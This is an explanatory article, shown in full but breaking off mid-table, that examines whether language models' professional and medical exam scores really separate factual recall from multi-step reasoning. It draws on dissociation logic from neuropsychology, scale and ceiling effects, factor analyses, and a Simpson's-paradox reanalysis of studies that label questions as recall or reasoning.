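# Factual recall and multi-step reasoning in language models' professional exam scores

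## The claim, the exams and what a dissociation means

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which they learn to do from very large collections of writing. Since late 2022, researchers have given these models the qualifying exams for doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial analysts, and the models now pass many of them. It is less clear what a pass shows about a model. A person can answer an exam question by remembering a fact, or by combining several facts with the details of a case. According to a common account, ordinary chatbots recall facts well but combine them badly, and newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, have closed this gap.

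There is evidence for that account, but it treats several claims as one. Differences in difficulty between questions explain the pattern people usually cite in its favour about as well as the account does.

### How researchers give a model an exam

Researchers mostly use multiple-choice exams because a script can mark them. They take practice questions that come with an answer key, send the model each question and its options as text, ask for a letter, and compare it with the key. Noever and Ciolino (2023), in *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset*, did this for 1,149 certifications, from cloud computing to wine tasting. They told the model it was an expert in the relevant certification and specified the answer format. They gave no worked examples (a "zero-shot" test), set the model's randomness to zero where they could, and counted any score above 70% as a pass. OpenAI's GPT-3, released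 in 2020, passed about 39% of the exams.

The meaning of a pass mark depends on the number of questions and on the chance rate, which is the score expected from random guessing. With four options per question, the chance rate is 25%. A model that knew the answers to 60% of the questions and guessed blindly at the rest would gain another 10 points by luck, for an expected score of 70%. Noever and Ciolino's exams contain 6,137 questions in total, or between five and six per exam. On a five-question exam, a model needs four right answers to clear 70%, and a model whose true accuracy is 60% would get at least four right about one time in three. A count of passes on very short exams is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability in any single profession.

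The exam a model takes may also differ from the one people take. Frenkel and Emara (2023), in *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering*, started with 100 practice questions for the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, a first step towards an engineering licence in the United States. They could use only 47, because the rest depended on diagrams or other material that the models could not process at the time.

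GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in that study, are chat models. Developers make a chat model by tuning a text-predicting model to follow instructions, usually with further training towards replies that people like. Chat models start answering almost immediately. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, have had extra training to write a long series of intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought. This can help because each written step becomes part of the model's input for the next, so the model does not have to work out everything at once.

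The two kinds of model are not sharply distinct. A chat model will also write a chain of thought when prompted to, and Frenkel and Emara cite early work by Shakarian and colleagues in which ChatGPT did much better at mathematical word problems when it had to show its work. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, a setting that turns the long reasoning stage on or off. Public leaderboards now list the same model several times, once for each setting.

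### Three claims in one

Taken apart, the account makes three claims:

1. Chat models do well on questions about common facts.
2. Chat models do worse on questions that turn on a rare fact or need several steps.
3. Reasoning models improve on chat models most where the questions are hard.

The "or" in the middle claim joins two different properties, needing many steps and needing a rare fact. A tax question that chains five textbook rules has many steps but needs no rare fact. A question about the filing deadline under a little-used provision has one step, which is recalling a rare fact. Writing out intermediate steps should help with the first question. It is much less obvious how it would help with the second, unless the model has learned the deadline but can only recall it indirectly. Exam questions that people find hard often have both properties, so comparing easy questions with hard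 ones cannot show which property lowered the scores. Studies that compare recall questions (those labelled as answerable by retrieving a stated fact) with reasoning questions (those labelled as needing several inferences that combine facts with the details of a case) have the same problem, because the labels depend on someone's judgement and don't measure how rare the facts are.

The account grew out of a burst of exam studies in 2023, many of which Frenkel and Emara review. Humar and colleagues found that ChatGPT failed a plastic surgery exam despite impressive baseline medical knowledge, and attributed this to questions that needed complex, context-dependent decisions. Gilson and colleagues reported a passing score on the US medical licensing exam, but markedly lower accuracy on the more difficult questions. Pursnani and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored about 75% on an environmental engineering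 exam but failed at long calculations, sometimes after picking the right formula. Shakarian and colleagues found that ChatGPT got word problems wrong more often when they needed more additions and subtractions.

The last of these results comes closest to isolating the number of steps. The others mostly describe, after the fact, what the wrong answers had in common. Some findings in the same literature fit the claim less well. Giannos and Delardas, also in Frenkel and Emara's review, found ChatGPT weak on UK admissions tests where the questions called for specific prior knowledge, which is a failure of recall. Frenkel and Emara's own scores were 51% for GPT-3.5 and 76% for GPT-4, so chat models differed widely in ability even without a reasoning stage. All of these systems are now out of date, and reasoning models have since passed all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA)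 exams, but the 2023 view that language models have good memory and poor reasoning persists.

### Single and double dissociation

To say that recall and reasoning are separable in language models is to claim a dissociation, a term from the study of brain injury. A dissociation occurs when damage to one part of the brain impairs a patient's performance on one task but not another. In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained why this doesn't show that the brain handles the two tasks separately. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes Teuber's example, in which injury to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs people's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. These lobes may serve sight in particular, or they may serve both senses and damage may impair sight more easily.

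Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who shows the reverse pattern. The two cases together are called a double dissociation. In a famous example that Davies gives, the patient HM could repeat back six digits after surgery but could not form new long-term memories. KF, after a head injury, could barely repeat one digit but learned new material normally. Either case alone could mean that one kind of memory was more demanding than the other, but the two together made that hard to maintain. They also undermined the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that everything in long-term memory had to pass through the short-term store.

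The psychologist Tim Shallice later gave the example of a hypothetical patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Reading rare words takes more of the same resources, so the difference is not evidence of separate brain systems for common and rare words. Shallice called this a resource artefact. A chat model that answers questions about common diseases but makes mistakes on rare ones has the same profile.

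Shallice also showed that some double dissociations are open to the same objection. Suppose patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does the reverse. One damaged system can produce this pattern if performance on task I holds up under mild damage and then collapses, performance on task II declines steadily, and A has the milder injury. The results rule out this explanation only if A does better than B on one task and worse than B on the other.

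For language models, a crossover would mean that the chat model beats the reasoning model on recall questions and loses to it on reasoning questions. The common account is only that reasoning models gain more on one kind of question than on the other. This is a single dissociation, so Teuber's objection fully applies.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pressed the point further. They argued that a single process can mimic single and double dissociations alike, and proposed a stricter test, the reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, state it formally. Let *p* be the one ability behind two tasks, and let the scores be *t*₁ = *g*₁(*p*) and *t*₂ = *g*₂(*p*), where each function only ever rises or only ever falls as *p* grows. Then the two scores must always move together, or always move in opposite directions. A reversed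 association is a set of results in which they do both. Suppose that three models score 70%, 90% and 85% on recall questions and 50%, 60% and 80% on reasoning questions. From the first model to the second both scores rise. From the second to the third recall falls while reasoning rises, and no single ability can do that. (If one assumes that more ability never lowers a score, which seems safe for exams, the fall alone is enough.)

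Even this would show only that there are at least two processes. Kadlec and van Rooij construct a case in which one process depends entirely on the other and a reversed association still appears. Davies accepts such limits because scientists infer the best explanation from the evidence and don't need a proof. But Davies also notes that neuropsychologists assume all healthy people share the same basic mental architecture and that injury only removes parts of it. This assumption fits badly when comparing language models from different companies, which differ in size, training text and much else. The difference between two such models is nothing like the removal of one part. Comparing one model with its reasoning mode on and off is a much closer match.

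### Points, odds and ceilings

A single dissociation can be hard to interpret even when the numbers look decisive. In an invented example, a chat model scores 90% on recall questions and 60% on reasoning questions, while a reasoning model scores 96% and 80%.

| | Recall questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 90% | 60% |
| Reasoning model | 96% | 80% |
| Gain in percentage points | 6 | 20 |
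| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Share of errors removed | 60% | 50% |
| Odds ratio after correction for guessing (four options) | 2.73 | 3.14 |

In percentage points, the reasoning model improves on the chat model by more than three times as much on reasoning questions as on recall questions, which matches the account. But its odds of success, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, improve equally on both. They rise from 90/10 = 9 to 96/4 = 24 on recall questions and from 60/40 = 1.5 to 80/20 = 4 on reasoning questions, a factor of 2.67 in each case. Measured by the share of the chat model's errors removed, the improvement is larger on recall questions, at 60% compared with 50% on reasoning questions.

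None of these measures is wrong. When a gain depends on the kind of question, statisticians call this an interaction, and whether there is one here depends on the scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that in experiments measuring the probability of a response, the probability is of interest only for what it reflects about something underneath, so researchers have to say how the two are related before they can interpret an interaction. If each model has a single ability, and its log odds of answering a question correctly equal that ability minus the question's difficulty, then the table's first two rows are exactly what we would see if the reasoning model had 0.98 more units of the same ability, with no separate faculty of reasoning.

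The last row of the table corrects for guessing on multiple-choice questions. If a quarter of blind guesses succeed, a model that scores 60% knew about 47% of the answers. With this correction, the odds ratios are 2.73 and 3.14, so a modest interaction reappears.

An interaction survives any rescaling that keeps the scores in order if the lines on its graph cross. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains, in a passage on measurement theory, that some such rescaling can always remove the interaction if the lines do not cross. If the chat model had scored 98% on recall and the reasoning model 96%, no such rescaling could have turned the reasoning model's loss into a gain. This is the same crossover that the neuropsychologists describe, reached here from statistics. A two-point gap would be weak evidence, though, because a score of 96% on a 100-question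 exam has a standard error of about two points.

There is also a ceiling effect. A model at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while a model at 60% can gain 40, so the recall questions could never have shown a 20-point gain. In practice the ceiling may be below 100%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted curves to the best scores over time and estimated that they level off at about 94% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and at about 92% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Mistakes in the answer key are one likely reason. If 4% of the keyed answers are wrong, a model that scores 96% may already be answering every question correctly.

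Switching to odds does not solve this problem, because odds change sharply near the ceiling. One more right answer in a hundred raises them from 24 to 32 at a score of 96%, but only from 4 to 4.3 at 80%. A better solution is to choose recall and reasoning questions on which the chat model scores the same, say 60% on both. If the reasoning model then scores 80% on one kind and 65% on the other, the gains differ on every scale. The choice of scale therefore can't explain the difference, though a single ability still could if the two kinds of question depend on it to different degrees.

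### Whether separate abilities appear across many models

Another way to look for separate abilities is to test many models and see which scores rise and fall together. Psychologists have done this with people for over a century. They use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would account for the correlations between many tests. If recall and reasoning were separate abilities in language models, factor analysis might yield a factor for each.

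In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and named them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variance. The factors don't match a split between knowledge and reasoning, though people sometimes cite them as support for one. No factor for knowledge emerged. Of the tasks that Burnell and colleagues had marked in advance as tests of domain knowledge, one (TruthfulQA, which uses common misconceptions as traps) went with reasoning, while two others went with comprehension. MMLU was split between reasoning and comprehension. The three factors also fit the data poorly, with a fit index of 0.70 where social scientists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with only 29 models. All 29 date from before reasoning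 models existed.

Later analyses of larger samples mostly find one dominant factor. The newest, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), uses a July 2026 leaderboard. On the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the standard test for the number of factors kept just one. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. Still, several factors predicted the score on a left-out benchmark somewhat better than a single average did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best, so there is some structure beyond general ability. But Zhu was looking for a factor specific to paid professional work and did not test for a division between recall and reasoning.

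The dominant factor does not prove that language models have a single ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors are often proxies for model size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything and so their scores on different tests correlate. In Zhu's data the dominant factor follows release date, for much the same reason. Developers improve memory and reasoning together from one release to the next, so the two look like one ability.

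The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used a rule that admits more factors than Zhu's and found eight, including separate ones for answering questions in a specialist domain and for graduate-level reasoning. This is closer to the evidence the account requires, though the researchers had language models name the factors from the tasks most strongly tied to each.

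Reasoning models may have begun to weaken the correlations. Krakauer split models by period and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The leading component (similar to a factor) explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer tentatively describes the new division as depth of search against breadth of recall. This fits the account, but the later period contains only four models, and the recall side includes GSM8K, school arithmetic problems that take several steps to solve.

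Answers to individual questions give more detail than whole-benchmark scores. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the answers of 1,000 models with freely downloadable weights to estimate the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU test questions. They conclude that the total score mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts. About 22% of the top 50 models on the science and mathematics questions would be missing from a top 50 chosen by total score. After allowing for guessing, they also found that the more able models lost accuracy more steeply as questions needed deeper reasoning. This would be unexpected if those models owed their lead to better reasoning.

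The closest match to Teuber's second patient comes from work with ADeLe, a set of scales for describing models' abilities. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, scores on the knowledge scales mostly follow model size, while scores for quantitative and logical reasoning are higher in models that use a chain of thought. Size and chain-of-thought reasoning are thus each linked mainly to a different kind of ability. However, the evidence is correlational, and the models differ in more than size and reasoning training. It also doesn't show a crossover, which would require a reasoning model that had become worse at recalling facts.

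## Sorting exam questions into recall and reasoning

Exam questions do not come labeled as recall or reasoning, so scoring the two separately requires sorting the questions first. Some researchers use Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education. Others ask clinicians to label the questions, or train a classifier on existing labels. The definition of reasoning varies between these methods, and even trained people using the same definition can disagree on nearly one question in five.

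### Bloom's taxonomy

The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published a ranking of learning goals in 1956. Its current form has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Wei (2025), in *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams*, classed the first two levels as lower-order thinking and the other four as higher-order thinking. Two radiologists separately sorted 150 text-only practice questions into these groups, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. They put 46 questions in the lower group and 104 in the higher one. Wei does not report how often the radiologists initially disagreed.

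Wei tested five chat models in late 2023. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored 74% on lower-order questions and 57% on higher-order ones, which fits the common account that models are better at recall than reasoning. GPT-4 did not fit this pattern, scoring 83% and 84%. Claude's gap is only about twice its standard error because there were so few lower-order questions.

A higher-order question can also take only one step, such as applying one rule to one patient. Wei's higher-order group includes 12 questions on calculation and classification, and placing a finding in a published classification may require little more than remembering the classification. Claude scored 42% on those 12 questions and 66% on the 35 about described image findings. This gap is wider than the one between the two main groups, but it is based on very few questions.

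### Clinicians' judgement

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a much larger attempt, and did measure agreement, in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, later revised as *Reasoning or Knowledge* (2026). Their definitions are closer to the common account than Bloom's levels are. A reasoning question, which they call "reasoning-heavy", needs several clinical steps, a synthesis of findings, or a diagnosis reached through intermediate inferences. A recall question, which they call "knowledge-heavy", needs one fact, association, mechanism or definition. They told their annotators to judge only the thinking that leads to the answer, not the question's length or difficulty.

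Two medically trained co-authors applied these definitions to the same 100 questions and agreed on 82. If they had each assigned the two labels at random and equally often, they would have agreed on about 50, so their agreement was about 64% of the way from chance to perfect. This is respectable for a judgement of this kind, but the labels of many questions still depend on who reads them.

The 100 questions came from *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a set of hard medical questions already labelled "Reasoning" or "Understanding". Zuo and colleagues report that they considered using experts to label the questions, but gave the job to GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released in 2024. The doctors in Thapa and colleagues' study agreed with GPT-4o's labels 79% of the time. Thapa and colleagues, however, describe the labels as the work of experts, and treat the mismatch as a sign of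 how subjective the task is.

When Zuo and colleagues had medical experts review a sample of MedXpertQA's labels, the experts found 28 of 490 wrong on the text questions, or about 6%, far below the 21% mismatch that Thapa and colleagues found. Much of the gap may come from the different procedures. A reviewer who sees a proposed label can accept it if it is defensible, while an annotator who labels a question from scratch may choose the other label when both are defensible. The samples also differed, because Thapa and colleagues used equal numbers of recall and reasoning questions, while about three-quarters of MedXpertQA's text questions are labeled as reasoning.

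GPT-4o does not sort questions consistently. When Thapa and colleagues tested it as a classifier, it matched only 62% of the labels that Zuo and colleagues had used GPT-4o to produce for MedXpertQA. Zuo and colleagues had given the model expert-written explanations of the answers and told it to distinguish reasoning from general difficulty, so the labels may depend heavily on the instructions.

### A classifier and a word count

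Thapa and colleagues wanted labels for more than 12,000 questions, too many for their two annotators. They therefore took PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical papers, and trained it further on the MedXpertQA labels. The resulting classifier estimates the probability that a question is a reasoning question. On the 100 held-out questions, it agreed with the MedXpertQA labels on 81% and with the medical experts also on 81%. On 100 questions from other sources, it agreed with the experts on 85%.

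A rule that used only a question's word count matched 72% of the labels on the first set. Guessing would match 50%, so the rule scored 22 points above chance, compared with the classifier's 31. In the training data, reasoning questions average 115 words and recall questions 64.

Length is a reasonable clue that a question tests reasoning, because a case with several findings takes more words to describe. But an examiner can write a long case that tests only a simple fact. In an example from Thapa and colleagues, a 47-year-old woman has been thirsty for three weeks. The question lists her medicines, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results, then asks for the best screening test for kidney damage. The classifier labelled the question reasoning, but the expert labelled it recall, presumably because anyone who spots the likely diabetes only has to remember the test.

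The reverse happened with a short, three-sentence question about which clotting factor a boy lacks. He has bleeding gums and joints, and his uncles have the same problem. The expert labelled the question reasoning, and the classifier labelled it recall. The expert's labels are not always more convincing than the classifier's. The expert also gave the reasoning label to a question about which cancer was most common in a particular study of French nuclear workers, although answering it seems to require either knowing the result or guessing from general knowledge about cancer.

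### The gap in the sorted scores

Thapa and colleagues applied the classifier to 11 sets of biomedical questions and labelled 32.8% of the 12,609 questions as reasoning. They conclude that current tests largely measure factual recall.

That percentage depends heavily on the choice of question sets. The share of reasoning questions is 98% in MedBullets, 65% in MedQA (practice questions for the US licensing exam) and about 4% in PubMedQA. A third of all the questions come from MedMCQA, a collection from Indian entrance exams, where the share is 8.5%. MedBullets is included twice, once with four answer options and once with five. The percentage also depends on the classifier's cut-off, because a question counted as reasoning only if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.75. A lower cut-off would have produced a larger share.

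Every general-purpose model tested scored higher on recall questions. GPT-4o scored 73.0% on recall and 58.5% on reasoning. Two reasoning models from early 2025 had smaller gaps. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3% on recall and 64.3% on reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.0% and 68.9%. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small reasoning model for medicine, scored 56.9% and 44.8%. Taken at face value, these figures support the common account in two ways, because reasoning questions are harder for all the models and the reasoning models from DeepSeek and OpenAI narrow the gap.

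But the two groups of questions contain different mixes of datasets. MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning questions and only 9% of the recall questions, and it is much harder than MedQA. GPT-4o scores 28% on recall and 26% on reasoning in MedXpertQA, compared with 91% and 87% in MedQA. Thapa and colleagues report the scores and question counts for each dataset, so readers can recalculate the totals without MedXpertQA.

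| | Recall, all sets | Reasoning, all sets | Recall, without MedXpertQA | Reasoning, without MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 83.6% |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 81.2% | 85.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 56.9% | 44.8% | 61.1% | 64.0% |

All four gaps reverse. (The same calculation with every set included reproduces the published totals to within about half a point.) Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, in which pooling unequal groups creates a difference that the groups don't show.

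Dropping one set is a crude correction, because the remaining ten still have uneven mixes of recall and reasoning questions. It is better to keep all 11 and weight the recall and reasoning scores so that each set contributes equally to both. GPT-4o's gap then falls from 14.5 points to 1.3, DeepSeek-R1's to 0.7 and o4-mini's to 0.3, while HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scores about four points higher on reasoning than on recall. These weighted figures are rough, because MedBullets has only seven recall questions and the medical part of GPQA has only 15 reasoning questions.

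MedXpertQA is hard for at least two reasons that have little to do with reasoning. One is that its text questions have ten options each, while most questions in the other sets have five or fewer. If GPT-4o either knew each answer or guessed at random, its score of 26% on the MedXpertQA reasoning questions would have been about 38% with four options. This change would narrow GPT-4o's overall gap by about four points.

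That estimate may be low. The two versions of MedBullets use the same questions, but GPT-4o's score on the reasoning questions fell from 77.4% with four options to 73.4% with five. If the model had guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, its score would have fallen by only 1.5 points. A model that partly knows the right answer can still choose an added wrong one, and MedXpertQA adds several wrong options.

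The second reason is how Zuo and colleagues selected the questions for MedXpertQA. They started with 26,675 text questions and kept fewer than one in ten. They used records of people's answers to remove easy questions, and also removed any question that at least one of three small models answered correctly in all four attempts. One of these models was Llama-3.1-8B, which Thapa and colleagues later used for most of their experiments. Zuo and colleagues also used GPT-4o's answers in the selection. These models' low scores on MedXpertQA are therefore partly a result of the selection.

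Some difference between recall and reasoning may still be real. Within MedQA, which has hundreds of questions of each kind, all three general-purpose models score three to five points higher on recall. Labeling errors would also make any real gap look smaller. If a fifth of the questions in each group belong in the other, a true gap of five points shows up as three. But the same three models score higher on reasoning in questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and in the health and biology part of MMLU. The direction of the gap depends on the source of the questions, and the large, consistent gap in the headline figures comes mostly from combining sources.

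### Whether the labels predict what helps

If the labels track a real difference in what a question requires, rather than just separating high scores from low ones, help with reasoning should raise scores mainly on the reasoning questions. Thapa and colleagues ran several experiments that can be used to check this, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model that Meta released in 2024.

Prompting the model to write a chain of thought gave the opposite result, raising its score by 8.5 points on recall questions (from 48.4% to 56.9%) and by 4.7 on reasoning questions (from 36.0% to 40.7%). MedXpertQA again accounts for most of the difference. The model scored 14% on that set's reasoning questions with or without a chain of thought, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Without MedXpertQA, the gains are about 9 points on recall and 8 on reasoning, whereas the labels would suggest a larger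 gain on reasoning.

Training on worked reasoning produced a similar pattern. The researchers trained the model on m23k, a set of about 23,000 medical questions, once with only the answers and once with long explanations written by DeepSeek-R1. Adding the explanations raised the final score by 8.0 points on recall questions and 8.8 on reasoning questions. Explanations from another collection, MedReason, lowered the reasoning score from 44.4% to 41.2% and hardly changed the recall score.

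The best evidence for the labels comes from a more selective experiment. Thapa and colleagues collected 7,627 questions that two small models usually got wrong and that the classifier rated as reasoning. For comparison they made equally large sets of hard recall questions and of hard questions chosen at random. They then added each set to the training of the m23k model in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's explanations. In reinforcement learning, it tried each question several times, and training strengthened the attempts that ended in the right answer. Thapa and colleagues give these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

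| Questions added | Supervised: recall | Supervised: reasoning | Reinforcement: recall | Reinforcement: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 47.1% | – | – |
| Hard reasoning | 60.5% | 49.1% | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| Hard recall | 60.1% | 47.1% | 62.7% | 48.7% |
| Hard, random | 60.0% | 47.9% | 62.6% | 48.9% |

In the supervised runs, the hard reasoning questions raised the reasoning score by two points and left the recall score alone. The hard recall questions did nothing for reasoning. This is a single dissociation in the expected direction, though a small one, since each reasoning score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. The mirror image is missing. If the labels picked out two separate skills, practice on hard recall questions might have raised the recall score, and it didn't. (It may be that learning one set of facts does little for questions about other facts.)

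Under reinforcement learning, the choice of training questions made almost no difference to the reasoning score, which reached 49.0% with hard reasoning questions and 48.7% with hard recall questions. All three question sets raised the recall score at least as much as the reasoning score. Thapa and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a model to drop irrelevant or inaccurate lines of thought, which would help with both kinds of question.

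They repeated the experiment with another small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the labels mattered more. Reinforcement learning on hard reasoning questions brought its reasoning score to 44.8%, compared with 42.7% after the same training on hard recall questions. But in both kinds of training, the reasoning questions also improved Qwen's recall score more than the recall questions did, so they may simply be better training material.

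Thapa and colleagues also tested how easily they could mislead the models. They started each model's answer with a wrong guess, followed by a remark that it should think again. They report larger declines on reasoning questions, but as with the gains from reasoning models, this finding depends on the scale. They measure each decline as a share of the original score. By that measure, MedReason-8B, a small medical model, lost 49% on recall and 59% on reasoning. In percentage points, it lost slightly more on recall (26.8) than on reasoning (24.4).

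### Two questions, step by step

The labels may predict so little because the number of steps a question takes depends partly on who answers it. Two of the examples from Thapa and colleagues show how.

The first has the recall label. A patient has severe hydrophobia, which in rabies means painful spasms at the attempt to drink. The doctor suspects rabies, has taken scrapings from the cornea, and needs to choose a test. The options are Negri bodies, antibodies to the virus, PCR and indirect immunofluorescence. Someone who remembers that laboratories examine corneal samples for rabies with fluorescent antibodies can choose immunofluorescence in one step. Someone who doesn't can still work through the options:

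1. Negri bodies are clumps of viral material inside nerve cells, and pathologists usually look for them in brain tissue after death. A corneal scraping is the wrong specimen.
2. Doctors look for antibodies to the virus in blood or spinal fluid, so the specimen is wrong for this test too.
3. PCR detects the virus's genetic material and immunofluorescence detects its proteins. Either could work on cells from the eye.

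This reader can eliminate two of the four options by reasoning, but choosing between the other two requires another fact, namely which test the examiner associates with corneal samples. Even that is debatable, because the classic method is direct immunofluorescence, while the option names the indirect form, and laboratories now also use PCR for rabies.

The second question has the reasoning label. A 45-year-old mechanic becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. The mechanic has never had asthma, and is pale and sweating, with contracted pupils, wheezing throughout the lungs, a pulse of 65 and an oxygen saturation of 97%. The question asks for the best treatment. A reader who works it out from basic medicine might go like this:

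1. Acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals from nerves to muscles and glands, narrows the pupils and airways and causes sweating. Since all three have happened at once, the body probably has too much of it.
2. Organophosphates, a group of pesticides, block the enzyme that breaks acetylcholine down. A tractor used for ploughing could well have pesticide on it, so poisoning is more likely than a first attack of asthma.
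3. Atropine blocks many of acetylcholine's effects, and pralidoxime gets the enzyme working again. One of the options combines the two.
4. The other options are worse. Inhaled asthma drugs might ease the wheezing but would leave the rest of the poisoning untreated. With oxygen at 97%, a breathing tube is not the first need. Succinylcholine is a muscle relaxant that would stop the patient breathing.

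Answering this takes half a dozen facts and several inferences, and no single clue is enough. It is a fair example of what the label is meant to cover.

A practised reader may skip this reasoning. Farm work, small pupils, sweating and wheezing are a stock description of organophosphate poisoning, and atropine with pralidoxime is the standard treatment. Anyone who has done enough practice questions can recall the treatment directly from the description. Thapa and colleagues describe the same process in their review of research on doctors' thinking. Clinicians store typical presentations as "illness scripts", and in routine cases they recognise the pattern without testing hypotheses one by one.

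Such a reader can answer the question about the mechanic from recall, but may need to think more about the one on the rabies specimen. A language model trained on large amounts of medical text could be in the same position. A correct answer about the mechanic doesn't show whether the model recalled it or reasoned its way to it. The label doesn't show this either, because the classifier uses only the words of the question.

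Some researchers therefore sort questions by how models or people perform on them. They may group questions by how many test-takers get them wrong or, as with a set called SciReas-Pro, select those on which models do better with a larger reasoning budget. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores each step of a model's written answer instead of labelling the question. One measure checks the fact in the step against outside sources, and the other estimates how much the step reduces uncertainty about the final answer. A step can score well on only one of these, for example if it brings the model closer to the right option but relies on a false fact, or if it states a true fact that doesn't help.

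## Scores on recall and reasoning questions, for chat and reasoning models

Researchers have used these imperfect labels to score many models separately on recall and reasoning questions. Some of the early results fit the common account well. In *Performance of ChatGPT on questions from the Brazilian College of Radiology*, Leitão, Salvador and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT in May and June 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5, on 165 text-only questions from a yearly test for trainee radiologists. They sorted the questions with Bloom's taxonomy. ChatGPT answered 38 of the 59 lower-order questions correctly (64.4%) but only 50 of the 106 higher-order ones (47.2%).

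The gap of 17 points is about twice its standard error, so the true gap could be much smaller. The gap may also have little to do with reasoning. Leitão and colleagues reviewed the 77 wrong answers and attributed them to missing knowledge, finding no illogical associations or misread questions. ChatGPT got 18 of the 20 physics questions right but fewer than half of the clinical ones. Leitão and colleagues suggest that its training text covered physics better than the specialized vocabulary of radiology. On anatomy, which mostly tests memory, ChatGPT got 2 out of 10.

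Another radiology study from 2023 found a larger gap. GPT-3.5 scored 84% on lower-order questions and 60% on higher-order ones, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). When the researchers then tested GPT-4, it did no better on the lower-order questions (80%) but much better on the higher-order ones, Radiology Business reported. On the common account, this single dissociation should appear in reasoning models, but GPT-4 was a chat model too.

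Results from other exams looked different. *Performance evaluation of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Bard on the official board examination* reports that on Japan's radiology board exam, GPT-4 scored 79.7% on lower-order questions, clearly beating ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but the three models did not differ significantly on higher-order questions. In *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology*, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 13 points on 347 questions, but neither model's score differed significantly between first-order and higher-order questions. So even before reasoning models, a newer chat model could improve mainly on reasoning, mainly on recall, or on both.

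### A French test of both kinds of model

*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025) provides a much larger comparison, using 32,603 French medical exam questions in three formats: multiple choice with one right answer, multiple choice with several right answers, and open-ended questions with a short written answer. GPT-4o labelled each question as understanding (a recall question) or reasoning. Bazoge checked 858 of the labels by hand and found 72 (8.4%) plainly wrong. All the questions come from one country's exam preparation, so the comparison avoids mixing unlike question sets, which produced most of the gap in Thapa and colleagues' pooled scores.

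Bazoge tested 14 models, half of them reasoning models. On questions with one right answer, the chat models scored on average 5.49 points lower on reasoning than on recall, and the reasoning models 2.15 points lower. On open-ended questions, the average gap was 7.79 points for the chat models and 7.29 for the reasoning models. The reasoning models' average gap was therefore less than half the chat models' on questions with one right answer, but only slightly smaller on open-ended questions.

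The averages are hard to trust, though, because they include models that scored too low to show much of a gap between recall and reasoning questions. Three of the seven reasoning models scored below 13% on the single-answer questions, where guessing would give 20%. Bazoge had removed every multiple-choice question that any of three small models answered correctly, so it is not surprising that other small models did worse than chance on the rest. Several reasoning models also reached a length limit before finishing their answers.

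Bazoge's comparisons of individual pairs are more useful. The first compares OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from April 2025, with GPT-4o. The second compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same Chinese developer. The third compares Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model from Meta, with a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The gains below are in points, calculated from Bazoge's scores.

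| Reasoning model over chat model | One right answer: recall | One right answer: reasoning | Open-ended: recall | Open-ended: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 over GPT-4o | 9.8 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| R1-trained Llama over Llama-3.3-70B | −0.5 | 10.9 | 19.8 | 17.5 |

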